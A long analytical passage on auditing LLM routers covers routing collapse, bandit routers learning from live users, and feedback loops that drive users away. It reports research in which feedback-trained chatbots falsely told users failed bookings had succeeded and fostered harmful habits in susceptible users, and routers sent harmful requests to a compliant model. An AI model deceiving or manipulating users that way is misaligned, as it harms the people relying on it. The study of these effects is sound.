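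Counting a router's options stops being useful once the router writes the instructions itself. A ten-word instruction from a vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10⁵⁰ possibilities for each model, or 166 bits. Comparison with random routing also stops being useful, because an answer that no model would give to the user's own words may be almost certain once an instruction asks for it. The Conductor could assign models to steps in 19,607 ways (14.3 bits), but its ability to write instructions matters far more. An auditor should treat a system like this as a model that writes text and test it as one.

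### A few bits with high stakes

One bit of selection can be enough to do serious harm. In tests by Kassem and colleagues, GPT-4o refused every plain harmful request and Mistral-7B complied with every one it received. Random routing between two such models would lead to compliance half the time, and a router could double that rate to 100% or reduce it to zero. The same applies when only one of two models handles a person in distress well.

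A rare event can become much more likely even when the average number of bits is low. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied proxies whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. They proved that a system can then get an extremely high proxy score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in what people want. Suppose an answer with a mistaken score of 10,000 normally appears once in a million requests. Raising that to once in a thousand adds about 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is less than a hundredth of a bit.

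A one-shot router with three models can't do that, because it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most three in a million, however high the answer's score. For rare disasters, the factor of K is therefore a much better guarantee than a small number of bits. Kwa and colleagues also found that optimizing the proxy keeps improving the real outcome if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The two reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, but they thought the errors probably weren't independent.

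To use the factor of K, an operator needs to estimate how often the pool would cause the disaster under random routing. If three models would each delete a customer's database once in ten million requests, a service with ten million requests a day should expect one deletion a day from any one-shot router whose choices are unrelated to the deletions. The worst possible one-shot router would cause at most three a day on average. If one deletion a day is already unacceptable, the operator has to change the pool or limit what its models can do, because an upper limit on the router's selection pressure won't lower that rate.

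## Measuring how much selection trained routers achieve

A one-shot router could in theory make some outcomes K times as common as random routing does, but only by sending the right requests to each model. Trained routers are rather poor at predicting which model will answer a given request correctly. Lu and colleagues measured this shortfall across 21 routing methods, five benchmarks and six encoders (the networks that turn a request into an embedding).

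### The routing plateau

The scores were so close that Lu and colleagues call the result a routing plateau. The top five methods were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average, and none of the differences they tested among them was statistically significant. Yet even the best combination of method and encoder fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle router, depending on the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the encoders.

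| Benchmark | Models in pool | Best method | Nearest neighbours | Points between first and fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39 | 80.39 | 0.04 |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38 | 68.36 | 0.07 |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51 | 67.16 | 0.52 |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12 | 82.08 | 0.23 |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.85 | 86.78 | 0.21 |

Nearest-neighbour lookup was never more than 0.35 points behind the best method. On Nine-by-30k, the top five methods stayed about as close together when cost counted towards the score, so the plateau isn't limited to λ = 0.

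To test whether the routers needed more training, Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 requests to 302,371, tripled the size of the encoder and trained the encoder along with the rest of the router. Eight routers gained 1.24 points on average, which left them 13.27 points below the oracle. Nearly all of the gain came from the extra data and from training the encoder, since a larger encoder alone added only 0.13 points. Nearest-neighbour lookup matched the eight routers' average of 69.38% using the extra data and the larger encoder, but without training the encoder.

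Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt before they can do much better. Cascades and orchestrators already see such evidence, so the plateau is a poor guide to how much selection they can achieve.

### Learning which models are good overall

Lu and colleagues argue that routers mainly learn which models are good in general. The best evidence for this comes from hard requests, which they define as those that only a small part of the pool gets right (at most three models out of nine, for example). On these requests, a model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. Hard requests made up 14% of Nine-by-30k but accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. Nearest-neighbour lookup succeeded on 34% of them, compared with at most a third, and probably fewer, for a random choice.

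The routers also used each model about as often on hard requests as on requests in general. They kept choosing the model with the best overall record, even though the correct answers to hard requests were spread much more evenly across the pool.

Routers with nearly equal scores often made different choices. Suppose two routers pick different models on 300 of 1,000 requests. At the typical rates on R2-Bench, exactly one router would succeed on about 49 of those 300, with the successes split roughly 26 to 23. The routers' overall accuracy would differ by only 0.3 points, but the outcome of about 49 requests would depend on which router the operator had installed.

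### Routing collapse

A router that relies on general ability can send nearly everything to one or two models, which is called routing collapse. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) found that several routers sent almost 100% of RouterBench requests to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model available, once the budget allowed it. An oracle router that broke ties in favour of the cheaper model sent fewer than 20% of them to GPT-4.

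An earlier version of the same paper, *When Routing Collapses*, attributed the collapse to small prediction errors that change the order of the models. Such errors can't be the whole explanation, because unbiased errors should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. When Lai and colleagues added unbiased errors to simulated scores, the expensive model won about 50% of the comparisons between equally good models. When they also gave each model a small fixed bonus for its general ability, the expensive model won 68% to 79%.

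They then split each score a trained router gives a model into the model's average score over all requests and the amount by which the particular request moves the score above or below that average. Suppose a router's predicted scores average 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.80 for a cheaper model, and no request moves either score more than 0.02 from its average. The router will then score GPT-4 higher on every request, even those that both models can answer. The table shows how often the expensive model scored higher when two models were equally good.

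| Type of router | Full score | Model's average only | Request's effect only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each model's performance | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Ranks pairs of models | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classifier | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

In the first three rows, the preference for expensive models comes almost entirely from the model's average. This supports the diagnosis by Lu and colleagues with a different kind of test. The classifier is an exception, so routers don't inevitably collapse onto the expensive model.

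Lai and colleagues also built a router, EquiRouter, that learns to pick the cheaper of two equally good models. On RouterBench, it matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89% of the cost of using that model for everything, while the best competing router needed 98%. Its peak accuracy was no higher than its competitors', so it saved money but was no better at finding the right model.

Routers can also learn to pick the smallest model almost every time. Garg and Sagtani ran four models on 12,000 everyday instructions, labelled each instruction with the smallest model that earned full marks on it, and trained three routers to predict the label. The smallest of the four models was the right label for 79.3% of the test instructions, and all three routers scored between 79.27% and 79.40% because they picked it almost every time. One router chose too small a model 621 times and too large a model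 once.

This is to be expected when a request's wording carries little information. If some feature of a request lowers the chance that the smallest model is enough from 79% to 60%, the smallest model is still the best guess. Accuracy stayed at 79.30% when Garg and Sagtani replaced the requests' features with random numbers, and also when they shuffled the labels.

Garg and Sagtani then gave the rarer labels more weight in training. The router recognised 55% of the instructions that needed the largest model, but its overall accuracy fell to 41.6%. They conclude that the task is learnable. The evidence for this is thin, because the router's success rate averaged over the four labels was only 31%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

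Which way a router collapses seems to depend on what the operator has it predict. A router that predicts performance will lean towards the strongest model the budget allows, whereas one that predicts the cheapest adequate model will lean towards the most common label.

### How much of the oracle gap is real

The distance to the oracle is a fair measure of a router's weakness only if a better router could close it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* tested routers on eight small models and four sets of questions. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, while the best router beat that model by 1.4 to 2.6 points, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the available gain. The samples of 200 to 300 questions were too small to rule out zero gain. But the requests may still contain useful information that another method could find.

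Part of the gap is luck, because the oracle gets credit if any model's one recorded answer happened to be right. To check for this, Lu and colleagues collected ten answers from each model to each of the 5,000 test requests in Nine-by-30k and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The best router scored 68.4%, so about 93% of the gap remained.

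This is good evidence that single-answer luck doesn't explain most of the gap, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Lu and colleagues didn't recalculate the router's accuracy with the new labels. If the router chose a model that succeeds seven times out of ten, the majority vote would count that choice as always correct, so the router's score might have risen too. It might also have fallen if the router often chose models that succeed less than half the time.

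*From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* reports results that can be true alongside this check, although the two seem to conflict. It rewrote each question five ways and ran each of six models five times on every version. The best-scoring model changed between samples for 64.5% of questions in a maths test and 97% in a graduate-level science test. If two models each succeed 90% of the time, the apparent winner will keep changing, but at least one of them will nearly always be right. The "best model" label is then very noisy even though the oracle's score is fairly stable.

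Luck in which answers were recorded matters more when the models are strong. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best single model scored 96.13%, and choosing the best model for each problem would have scored an estimated 97.40%. An oracle based on one recorded answer per model could score from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers the benchmark had kept. The average was about 98.0%, so roughly a third of the oracle's apparent lead over the best single model was out of reach for any router that chooses in advance. Chen's estimates of this unattainable part also depend on how the answers are graded, and range from 5.1 to 6.6 points on graduate-level science questions.

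Repeated sampling can't remove every kind of luck. Eight models that guessed at random on four-option questions would each get 25% right, but an oracle choosing among them would get 90%. Real models do better overall but probably still guess on some questions. A model that leans towards option B for no good reason may choose B all ten times. If B happens to be correct, a router can't predict that success from the request unless it has memorised the question.

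Grading errors can widen or narrow the measured gap. On medical exam questions, the AI judge used by Garg and Sagtani scored the largest model 50.7 points above the smallest, but grading against the answer key reduced the lead to 40.4 points. On MMLU, the same judge understated the lead. Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of what routing could gain are substantially inflated, but their MMLU result suggests the opposite. The oracle gap is therefore a rough upper limit on what a better router could gain. Nobody has established how much of it a router could close by reading the request alone.

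### Targets that are easier to predict

These results support the sceptics as far as correctness goes, because today's routers lack the knowledge they would need to get close to the worst possible routing.

But a router that has learned only each model's average can still select very effectively for any outcome that depends mainly on which model answers. Suppose Model A gets a thumbs-up on 70% of its answers and is wrong 10% of the time. Model B flatters its users, so it gets a thumbs-up on 80% but is wrong 20% of the time. Neither model's rates depend on the request. A router trained on approval needs to learn only the two approval rates to send everything to Model B. No router could get more approval from this pool, but users will get twice as many wrong answers as they would from Model A.

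Price and speed are often easy to predict. In Garg and Sagtani's tests, the smallest model's median response time was 1.7 seconds and the largest model's was 10.6, so a router needs hardly any information about a request to predict which will be faster. Lai and colleagues trained a small network to predict what each model would charge for a request, and replacing its predictions with the true costs made little difference to routing on RouterBench. None of these studies tested how well routers can predict user approval, and a low score on correctness doesn't imply they would be bad at it.

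Routers can also separate some kinds of request from others. One router that Kassem and colleagues tested was bad at judging difficulty but still sent nearly every harmful request to a model that complied.

A collapsed router hardly selects among requests, but it still decides which model almost everyone gets. If it collapses onto the smallest model in Garg and Sagtani's pool, users with medical exam questions will get a model that answers 43% of them correctly instead of one that answers 83%. Making the small model the default would do the same damage, but the operator would know that hard questions were going to it, whereas an operator who has installed a router may believe they are going to the large model.

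## Checking a router that keeps learning from its users

An operator can test a router with fixed parameters once and rely on the result until the models or the users change. A router that updates in use is harder to check, because its choices may change from month to month and its earlier choices may contribute to the change.

### One update in a bandit router

LinUCB, the bandit method that adds a bonus for uncertainty, is a common way to build such a router. In *OrcaRouter*, each model's score for a request is

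score = x·θ + α·√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is the request as a list of 424 numbers and θ is the list of weights learned for that model, so x·θ is the predicted reward. The rest is the bonus, which shrinks as A grows, where A is a running record of the requests the model has handled. The operator sets α, which controls how much uncertainty counts.

The arithmetic is simpler if the router only sorts requests into kinds. For each model, A is then 1 plus the number of requests it has handled of the same kind as the new one. The model's expected reward is its total reward on those requests divided by A, and its bonus is α/√A. Suppose α is 1 and a coding request arrives when the small model has handled 15 coding requests and the large model three.

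| | Small model | Large model, before | Large model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Total reward | 9.60 | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| Expected reward | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.516 |
| Bonus | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| Score | 0.850 | **1.000** | **0.963** |

The router's estimate for the large model is lower, but it sends the request there anyway, because three results are too few for a reliable estimate. This choice is called exploration. The router then calculates a reward, which with OrcaRouter's default weights is the answer's quality minus 0.4 times its cost and 0.3 times its delay, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with further deductions for failures such as malformed output. If the quality is 0.9, the cost 0.5 and the delay 0.4, the reward is 0.58.

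Only the large model's column changes, because nobody saw what the small model would have written. If the large model keeps getting 0.58, the router will send it seven more coding requests before its score drops below 0.85, then send the next one to the small model.

Thompson sampling instead explores by drawing a random value around each model's expected reward and picking the model with the highest draw. The spread of the draws is wider for models with fewer results. If the spreads equal the bonuses in the table, the router would pick the large model for this request about 43% of the time.

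Researchers disagree about which method explores better. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) studied a router that chooses among reward models. LinUCB often settled on a single option after a few batches, so the researchers switched to Thompson sampling. In OrcaRouter's tests, by contrast, Thompson sampling sent 73% of requests to one model and used only about two of the ten, while LinUCB used them all. An operator can't assume that either method will keep trying every model.

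### Replayed benchmarks and live users

BaRP, the router by Wei and colleagues, learns differently, and only before it goes into use. In training, it picks a model at random according to its current probabilities and compares the reward with the average for that batch. If the reward is 0.7 and the average is 0.6, the update makes BaRP slightly more likely to pick that model for similar requests. Across eight benchmarks, BaRP averaged 70.76%, compared with 68.48% for always using the largest model.

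OrcaRouter's developers switched off its exploration and updates before entering it on the RouterArena leaderboard, where it answered 75.54% of 8,400 questions correctly at $1.00 per thousand. They tested learning from feedback separately, by replaying stored results and showing the router only the result for the model it chose. Routers that started with no records and learned this way scored between 69.8 and 70.7 on the leaderboard's combined measure of accuracy and cost, while always using the best single model scored 70.3. The router they entered scored 72.1, and much of its lead probably came from the records it started with.

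The other recent designs were also tested on stored data. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* reports results on routing benchmarks. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) note that users rarely rate answers, so a router may be able to get grades for only a few of them. Their router picks the past answers most worth grading. They prove an upper limit on its lost reward that halves when the number of grades quadruples. They tested the router on popular models' stored answers, which GPT-4 had already judged.

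None of these four papers reports a test on live users. Replay is a reasonable way to compare accuracy, but the list of requests is fixed before the test starts, so a bad answer can't make anyone leave or ask for something else. A router could therefore do well on every replayed benchmark and still change its users in ways these tests can't detect. OpenAI's GPT-5 router did learn from live users, but we can't learn how it affected them from a description of its training signals.

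### How routing changes the data it learns from

By choosing which model answers, a router affects which users stay and what they ask next, and it then learns from those users and their requests. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, of whom 6,000 want quick answers and 4,000 want careful ones, and the router can't tell them apart. The quick model pleases 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. The careful model pleases 60% of the first group and 80% of the second. Each month, half of the displeased users leave and nobody joins. The quick model starts with slightly higher overall approval, so a router trained on approval sends everyone to it.

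| | Want quick answers | Want careful answers | Approval of quick model | Approval careful model would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 | 4,000 | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| After 1 month | 5,700 | 2,800 | 73.5% | 66.6% |
| After 2 months | 5,415 | 1,960 | 76.7% | 65.3% |
| After 3 months | 5,144 | 1,372 | 79.5% | 64.2% |

Approval rises by 9.5 points although nobody is getting better answers. About two thirds of the people who wanted careful answers have left. The quick model's lead has grown from 2 points to 15, so the data now support the router's choice much more strongly than at the start. A router that could tell the groups apart would have kept about 8,060 users instead of 6,516.

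Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. The shift can be in who uses the system, as here, or in how the same users respond, for instance if they come to prefer the style of answer they usually get. It isn't always bad. A collision warning system for drivers changes its future data by preventing crashes.

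The router in the example is myopic. None of its rewards depend on whether a user leaves next week, so training doesn't reward it for driving people away. It still drives them away because it does what pleases most users today.

Exploration doesn't reliably break the loop. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) studies platforms where satisfied users attract similar ones. In the simplest version of its setup, the chance that the next user prefers an option is proportional to that option's past successes plus its initial popularity. If Models A and B both started with a popularity of 1, and A has no successes while B has nine, the next user has a 1/11 chance of preferring A. When the bandit tries A on someone who doesn't want it, the failure lowers A's score, and B's successes bring in more people who prefer B.

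Shah and colleagues proved that a standard bandit method from the same family as LinUCB has some chance of never earning a reward from the best option. The method they designed also did better than trying options at random for a while before settling on one. It gives each request to the option with the least accumulated reward, so that no group of users builds up a lead, and commits only once it has enough evidence. But their goal was to help a platform move its users towards the most rewarding group, so a method can succeed by their standard even if it loses everyone who wants something else.

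The strength of the loop depends on whether people leave when a system serves them badly. Some evidence comes from recommender systems, which choose what articles, songs or videos to show. *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports that, in a commercial music service, whether users left was highly correlated with how well the recommendations matched their preferences. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a model in which new users resemble those who stayed, so a population that starts out balanced can become dominated by a single group. A coding assistant that an employer has bought for its staff would probably lose fewer badly served users than a free chatbot would.

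*ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a router that gives old results less and less weight, because suppliers change their models and prices without notice. This is sensible, but it also means that the preferences of users who have left lose influence sooner.

### Testing learners for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish present, revealed and pursued incentives. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the example above, an incentive to lose the careful users is present because approval rises once they leave, but training on single requests should keep it hidden.

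Hiding an incentive from a learner can be a good way to control it, but an engineer who doesn't know the incentive is there may reveal it to the learner by changing something else. Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In one of them, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all randomness from the first number in the next round. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and lowers it by σ², the first number's variance, a round later. A learner that takes the next round into account therefore does better by predicting more than 0.5 whenever σ² is above 0.25, while a myopic learner should keep predicting 0.

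The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Always cooperating would earn 0 per round, and always defecting would earn −0.5. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should still defect. Cooperating fails this test because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own future situation.

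Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Every learner still trained on immediate reward alone, and the measure of success stayed the same. But a learner that happened to cooperate tended to finish the interval with a better score and so be copied. Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more failures.

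The most important result for a bandit router involved no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. They set it to consider only immediate reward and to act at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it cooperated in 80% to 90% of rounds. The learner mostly repeated its previous action, so its estimate for cooperating came largely from rounds that followed cooperation. Those rounds give higher rewards whichever action it takes, so the estimate included the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round.

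A router could make the same mistake with long sessions. If it usually keeps a session with one model, that model's later results depend partly on its own earlier work, and the router may attribute them to its latest choice. This is an inference from five runs of a toy game. The learner in that game also had no access to its previous move, whereas an operator could give a router the session's history.

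Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment so that when one makes a sacrifice, the next learner gets the benefit. This reduced failures almost to the level of the plain learners in both tests, although the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and the interval was shortest.

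The next experiment simulated a news recommender. Users became more loyal if they liked the article at the top of the page, and grew more interested in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster and moved their interests further. After a few hundred steps, the users were typically all of one type. Context swapping did not work in this experiment.

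The researchers built both kinds of shift into this simulation, so its results can't show how common they are. The study does show that training for immediate reward doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, and that selecting among learners can undo that myopia even when nobody changes the objective.

### Recommenders and chatbots trained on user reactions

Later studies examined learners designed to optimize longer-term outcomes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that recommenders were traditionally myopic but that companies increasingly train them on long-term engagement. In its simulations, a recommender trained this way drove users toward the same preferences. The paper proposes using past records to predict how preferences would develop without the recommender, then penalizing the recommender for shifting them away from that prediction.

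Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why the time horizon matters with the example of a system that can show a user conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time, because the user dislikes them, but the user then becomes a believer and each later showing gains 100. Converting the user produces a net gain over three or more steps, but a system that counts only the next step would never begin. Carroll and colleagues still consider a short horizon an imperfect remedy, because it can create other incentives to influence people. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its simulations of repeated retraining, the variety of what each person consumed shrank over time under every recommender tested.

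Chatbots can adapt to their users more closely than routers can, because they write the answers themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, since the user couldn't see the error. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were open to this, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and behaved properly with the others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected little wrong.

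A router may be able to learn the same kind of targeting, although it can't invent a lie. If one model in the pool flatters people and the wording of a request shows that its author likes flattery, a router trained on approval could send those people to that model and everyone else to a better one. No experiment described here has tested a router for this, and the users in the chatbot study were language models.

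The best evidence from live users comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly on Love Reactions, hearts that users attach to about 0.1% of answers. The researchers chose this signal in part because it correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts to a share of answers ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

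A test on live traffic compared three versions of the model, with at least a million prompts each. Giving Love Reactions (hearts from users) a weight of 0.1 in training raised their rate by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The answers became more cheerful but scored lower for helpfulness, especially at the higher weight. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. A router trained on the same signal would favour whichever model in its pool already behaved this way.

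### Whether operators supply the outer loop

An operator who tries several versions of a router and keeps the one with the best user figures is doing something like population-based training. The versions might differ in the cost weight λ, the amount of exploration or the speed of forgetting. A comparison that covers a month of use takes longer-term effects into account, even if each version is perfectly myopic. This selection could reveal hidden incentives in routers, but that is an inference from the work of Krueger and colleagues, and none of the evidence below shows it happening in a deployed router.

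Suppose the operator of the service with 10,000 users gives two such groups of users different versions of the router for a month, one that always picks the quick model and one that always picks the careful model. At the start, their approval rates differ by 2 points. At the end of the month, the quick version has 73.5% approval and the careful version has 68.6%, a difference of almost 5 points. Most of that difference comes from people who have left and no longer vote, so an operator who compares the final figures is rewarding the quick version for losing users.

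Comparing retention removes this error, since departures count against a version, but it can reward a version that teaches less. In the earlier tutoring example, students who were given the answer learned less than those who got hints. If students come back whenever they are stuck, the model that gives away answers will have better retention.

Companies do watch such figures. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A New York Times report, republished as Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Users preferred one candidate version's answers and were more likely to return daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that version felt off.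 People chose between the models, and they had other information as well.

The nearest case for routers came in December 2025, when OpenAI withdrew automatic switching to reasoning models from free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports, citing an unnamed source, that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that the router had also increased the use of expensive models. OpenAI told WIRED that these users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that the company wanted to give them more control. If the unnamed source is right, OpenAI relied partly on a usage figure in deciding whether hundreds of millions of people would have a router.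 But this was a single decision, and it doesn't show repeated selection shaping how a router treats its users.

The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that repeated A/B tests on retention are an evolutionary process, because only updates that retain users are kept. It also says that each test supplies just one bit of information and that such tests probably have not shaped models much so far. Choosing the best of 20 router versions supplies at most 4.3 bits. That is little compared with training, but each version is a rule that applies to every request, so even a simple difference, such as always using the quick model, can change which users stay.

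### Checks for a router that updates in use

The operator can keep a frozen copy of the router from launch, along with a sample of requests from that time. Staff then run both routers on the old requests and on recent ones. If both do better on the recent requests than on the old ones, the users or their questions have changed, and the rise in the live figures didn't come from the router's updates. If the current router does worse than the frozen copy on the old requests, the updates have made it worse for the people who used to send them. The answers should be graded by experts or against an answer key, because ratings from current users leave out the people who were dissatisfied and left.

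The two routers will often pick different models, which isn't alarming in itself. OrcaRouter chose a different model for 16.7% of requests when someone rephrased them, because its top scores were close together. The quality of the answers matters more than how often the choices differ.

Neither router's results show who would have stayed under different routing. To find out, the operator needs a small group of users whose requests go to a random model from launch onwards. In the example, after three months, people who want careful answers would make up 34% of this group and 21% of everyone else. If the group started with 1,000 users, about 607 would remain, enough to make a 13-point gap very unlikely to be chance. The operator has to randomize which users are in the group, because if it randomizes individual requests instead, every user gets mostly routed answers and the mix of users can't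 diverge between groups.

Random routing gives the people in the group worse answers on average. This would be wrong for questions about drug doses, so the operator should keep such requests on a fixed, strong model. The comparison then won't measure how the router affects the people who ask them.

The operator should also log the probability with which the router chose each model. Suppose the large model gets 10% of 1,000 easy requests and succeeds on all of them, and gets 90% of 1,000 hard requests and succeeds on half. Its raw success rate is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%. Dividing each success by the probability of the choice gives 100/0.1 + 450/0.9 = 1,500 successes in 2,000 requests, or 75%, which is the rate the large model would have achieved if it had answered every request.

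This correction works only if every model has some chance of being picked. LinUCB always picks the model with the highest score, so its logs contain nothing about how the other models would have handled the same request. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* assumes a minimum probability for every model, which a designer can guarantee by making some choices at random. The correction also can't account for requests that departed users would have sent, because it applies only to requests that arrived.

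An auditor who reads only the router's own objective will miss the outer loop, in which the operator chooses between versions of the router. The operator should therefore keep a list of every version it has tried, the metric used to choose between them, the period that metric covered and whether it included users who had left. For each metric, the auditor can ask whether it would improve if dissatisfied users gave up, or if users became less able to manage without the product. If so, someone should check whether the chosen version won for that reason. Assigning versions to requests instead of users would, like context swapping, stop a version from benefiting from the departures it causes. But it would also hide which version caused them, and context swapping failed in the simulation that most resembled a real product.

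## Telling a faulty router from an operator's decision to save money

Someone who gets a poor answer from a cheap model can't tell whether the router made a mistake or did what its operator wanted. An auditor needs to know which, because that determines whether to fix the router or persuade the operator to spend more.

### Four causes of the same bad answer

Bad routing has four main causes. The operator may have set an objective that users would reject, such as one that weights cost very heavily. The proxy may miss something the operator wants. The router may mispredict how well a model will do on the proxy. Or the software may have a fault that sends the request to a model nobody chose.

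Take a small model that costs 0.05 and has a predicted success of 0.70, and a large one that costs 1.0 and has a predicted success of 0.85. With the cost weight λ at 0.2, the small model scores 0.8 × 0.70 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.55 and the large one scores 0.48, so the router picks the small model. The scores are equal when

0.15·(1 − λ) = 0.95·λ

which gives λ ≈ 0.136. An operator who sets λ above that has decided that 15 more successes per hundred requests aren't worth the price. If the predictions are right, the small model is the operator's choice and the router has done its job.

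Suppose the small model actually succeeds on only 40% of questions about tax. Its true score on them is 0.31, against 0.48 for the large model, so the router is wrong to choose it even by the operator's standard. However, at λ = 0.2 the small model remains the right choice until its true success rate falls below about 61%, so a router that predicts 70% when the true rate is 65% still picks the right model.

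But knowing that the small model solves 40% of tax questions isn't enough to identify the cause. In each column of this table, the small model answered the tax questions and λ was 0.2.

| | Software fault | Misprediction | Flawed proxy | Objective users reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answered | Small | Small | Small | Small |
| Model with the highest score | **Large** | Small | Small | Small |
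| Small model's predicted success | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Its success according to the labels | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Its success according to experts | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.70 |

The auditor works down the rows and stops at the first disagreement, which is shown in bold. The auditor first recalculates the scores from the router's log and checks whether the winning model is the one that answered. If it isn't, the auditor should check whether another rule, such as a usage limit, overrode the router before blaming a bug. The settings in the log also need to match the ones the operator approved, because a fault could load the wrong λ and leave every later calculation correct.

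Next, the auditor compares the predictions with the labels on new requests. Fifty tax questions are enough here, since a model with a true success rate of 70% would get 20 or fewer right less than once in ten thousand tries. Experts then judge whether those answers achieved what the operator wanted. If they agree with the labels, the remaining possible cause is λ. The large model needs the same checks, because the router should send it the tax questions at λ = 0.2 if its true success rate is above 94%. The log has no results for requests the large model never received, so someone has to run it on a sample of them.

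Several causes can be present together, and the wrong remedy can hide one of them. Suppose tax questions make up 10% of requests and the router gives every request the same two predictions. Lowering λ to 0.1 sends everything to the large model, which now scores 0.665 against the smaller model's 0.625. Complaints about tax stop, but the average cost per request rises from 0.05 to 1.00. Correcting the prediction for tax questions would have sent only those questions to the large model, at an average cost of 0.145. An operator who lowered λ will probably raise it again to reduce the bill, and the tax problem will come back.

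### Who pays for a better answer

λ is easier to argue about when converted to money. Suppose a request costs 10 cents on the large model and half a cent on the small one. For the requests above, the large model provides 15 more successes per hundred for an extra $9.50, or about 63 cents each. An operator who sets λ at 0.2 will pay at most 40 cents for an extra success, and so would choose the small model. A user who thought an extra success was worth $1.90 would set λ at 0.05 and choose the large model.

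On a free plan or a flat subscription, the operator pays for the models while users experience the failures. Those users would want the large model even if it succeeded on only one more request in a thousand, provided it was no slower. Finding that users want a lower λ is therefore a weak criticism, since most people want more of something when someone else pays for it. It would be fairer to ask whether they would keep the operator's setting if they had to pay the extra cost of a lower one.

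Users might prefer the small model if the large one is slow. In the example, the large model's advantage at λ = 0.05 is 0.095. A user who dislikes a few minutes' wait as much as a ten-point drop in the chance of success would be about equally happy with either model, and a more impatient user would prefer the small one.

Operators also have less reason to notice errors that save them money. Sending easy questions to the large model raises the next bill, whereas sending tax questions to the small model lowers it and leaves evidence only in answers that few people check. Mistakes in favour of the cheap model may therefore last longer without anyone intending it. This is only an inference from incentives, and most of the routers Lai and colleagues tested favoured the expensive model. If staff learn of such a mistake and choose to leave it, it becomes the operator's decision.

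### ChatGPT's GPT-5 router

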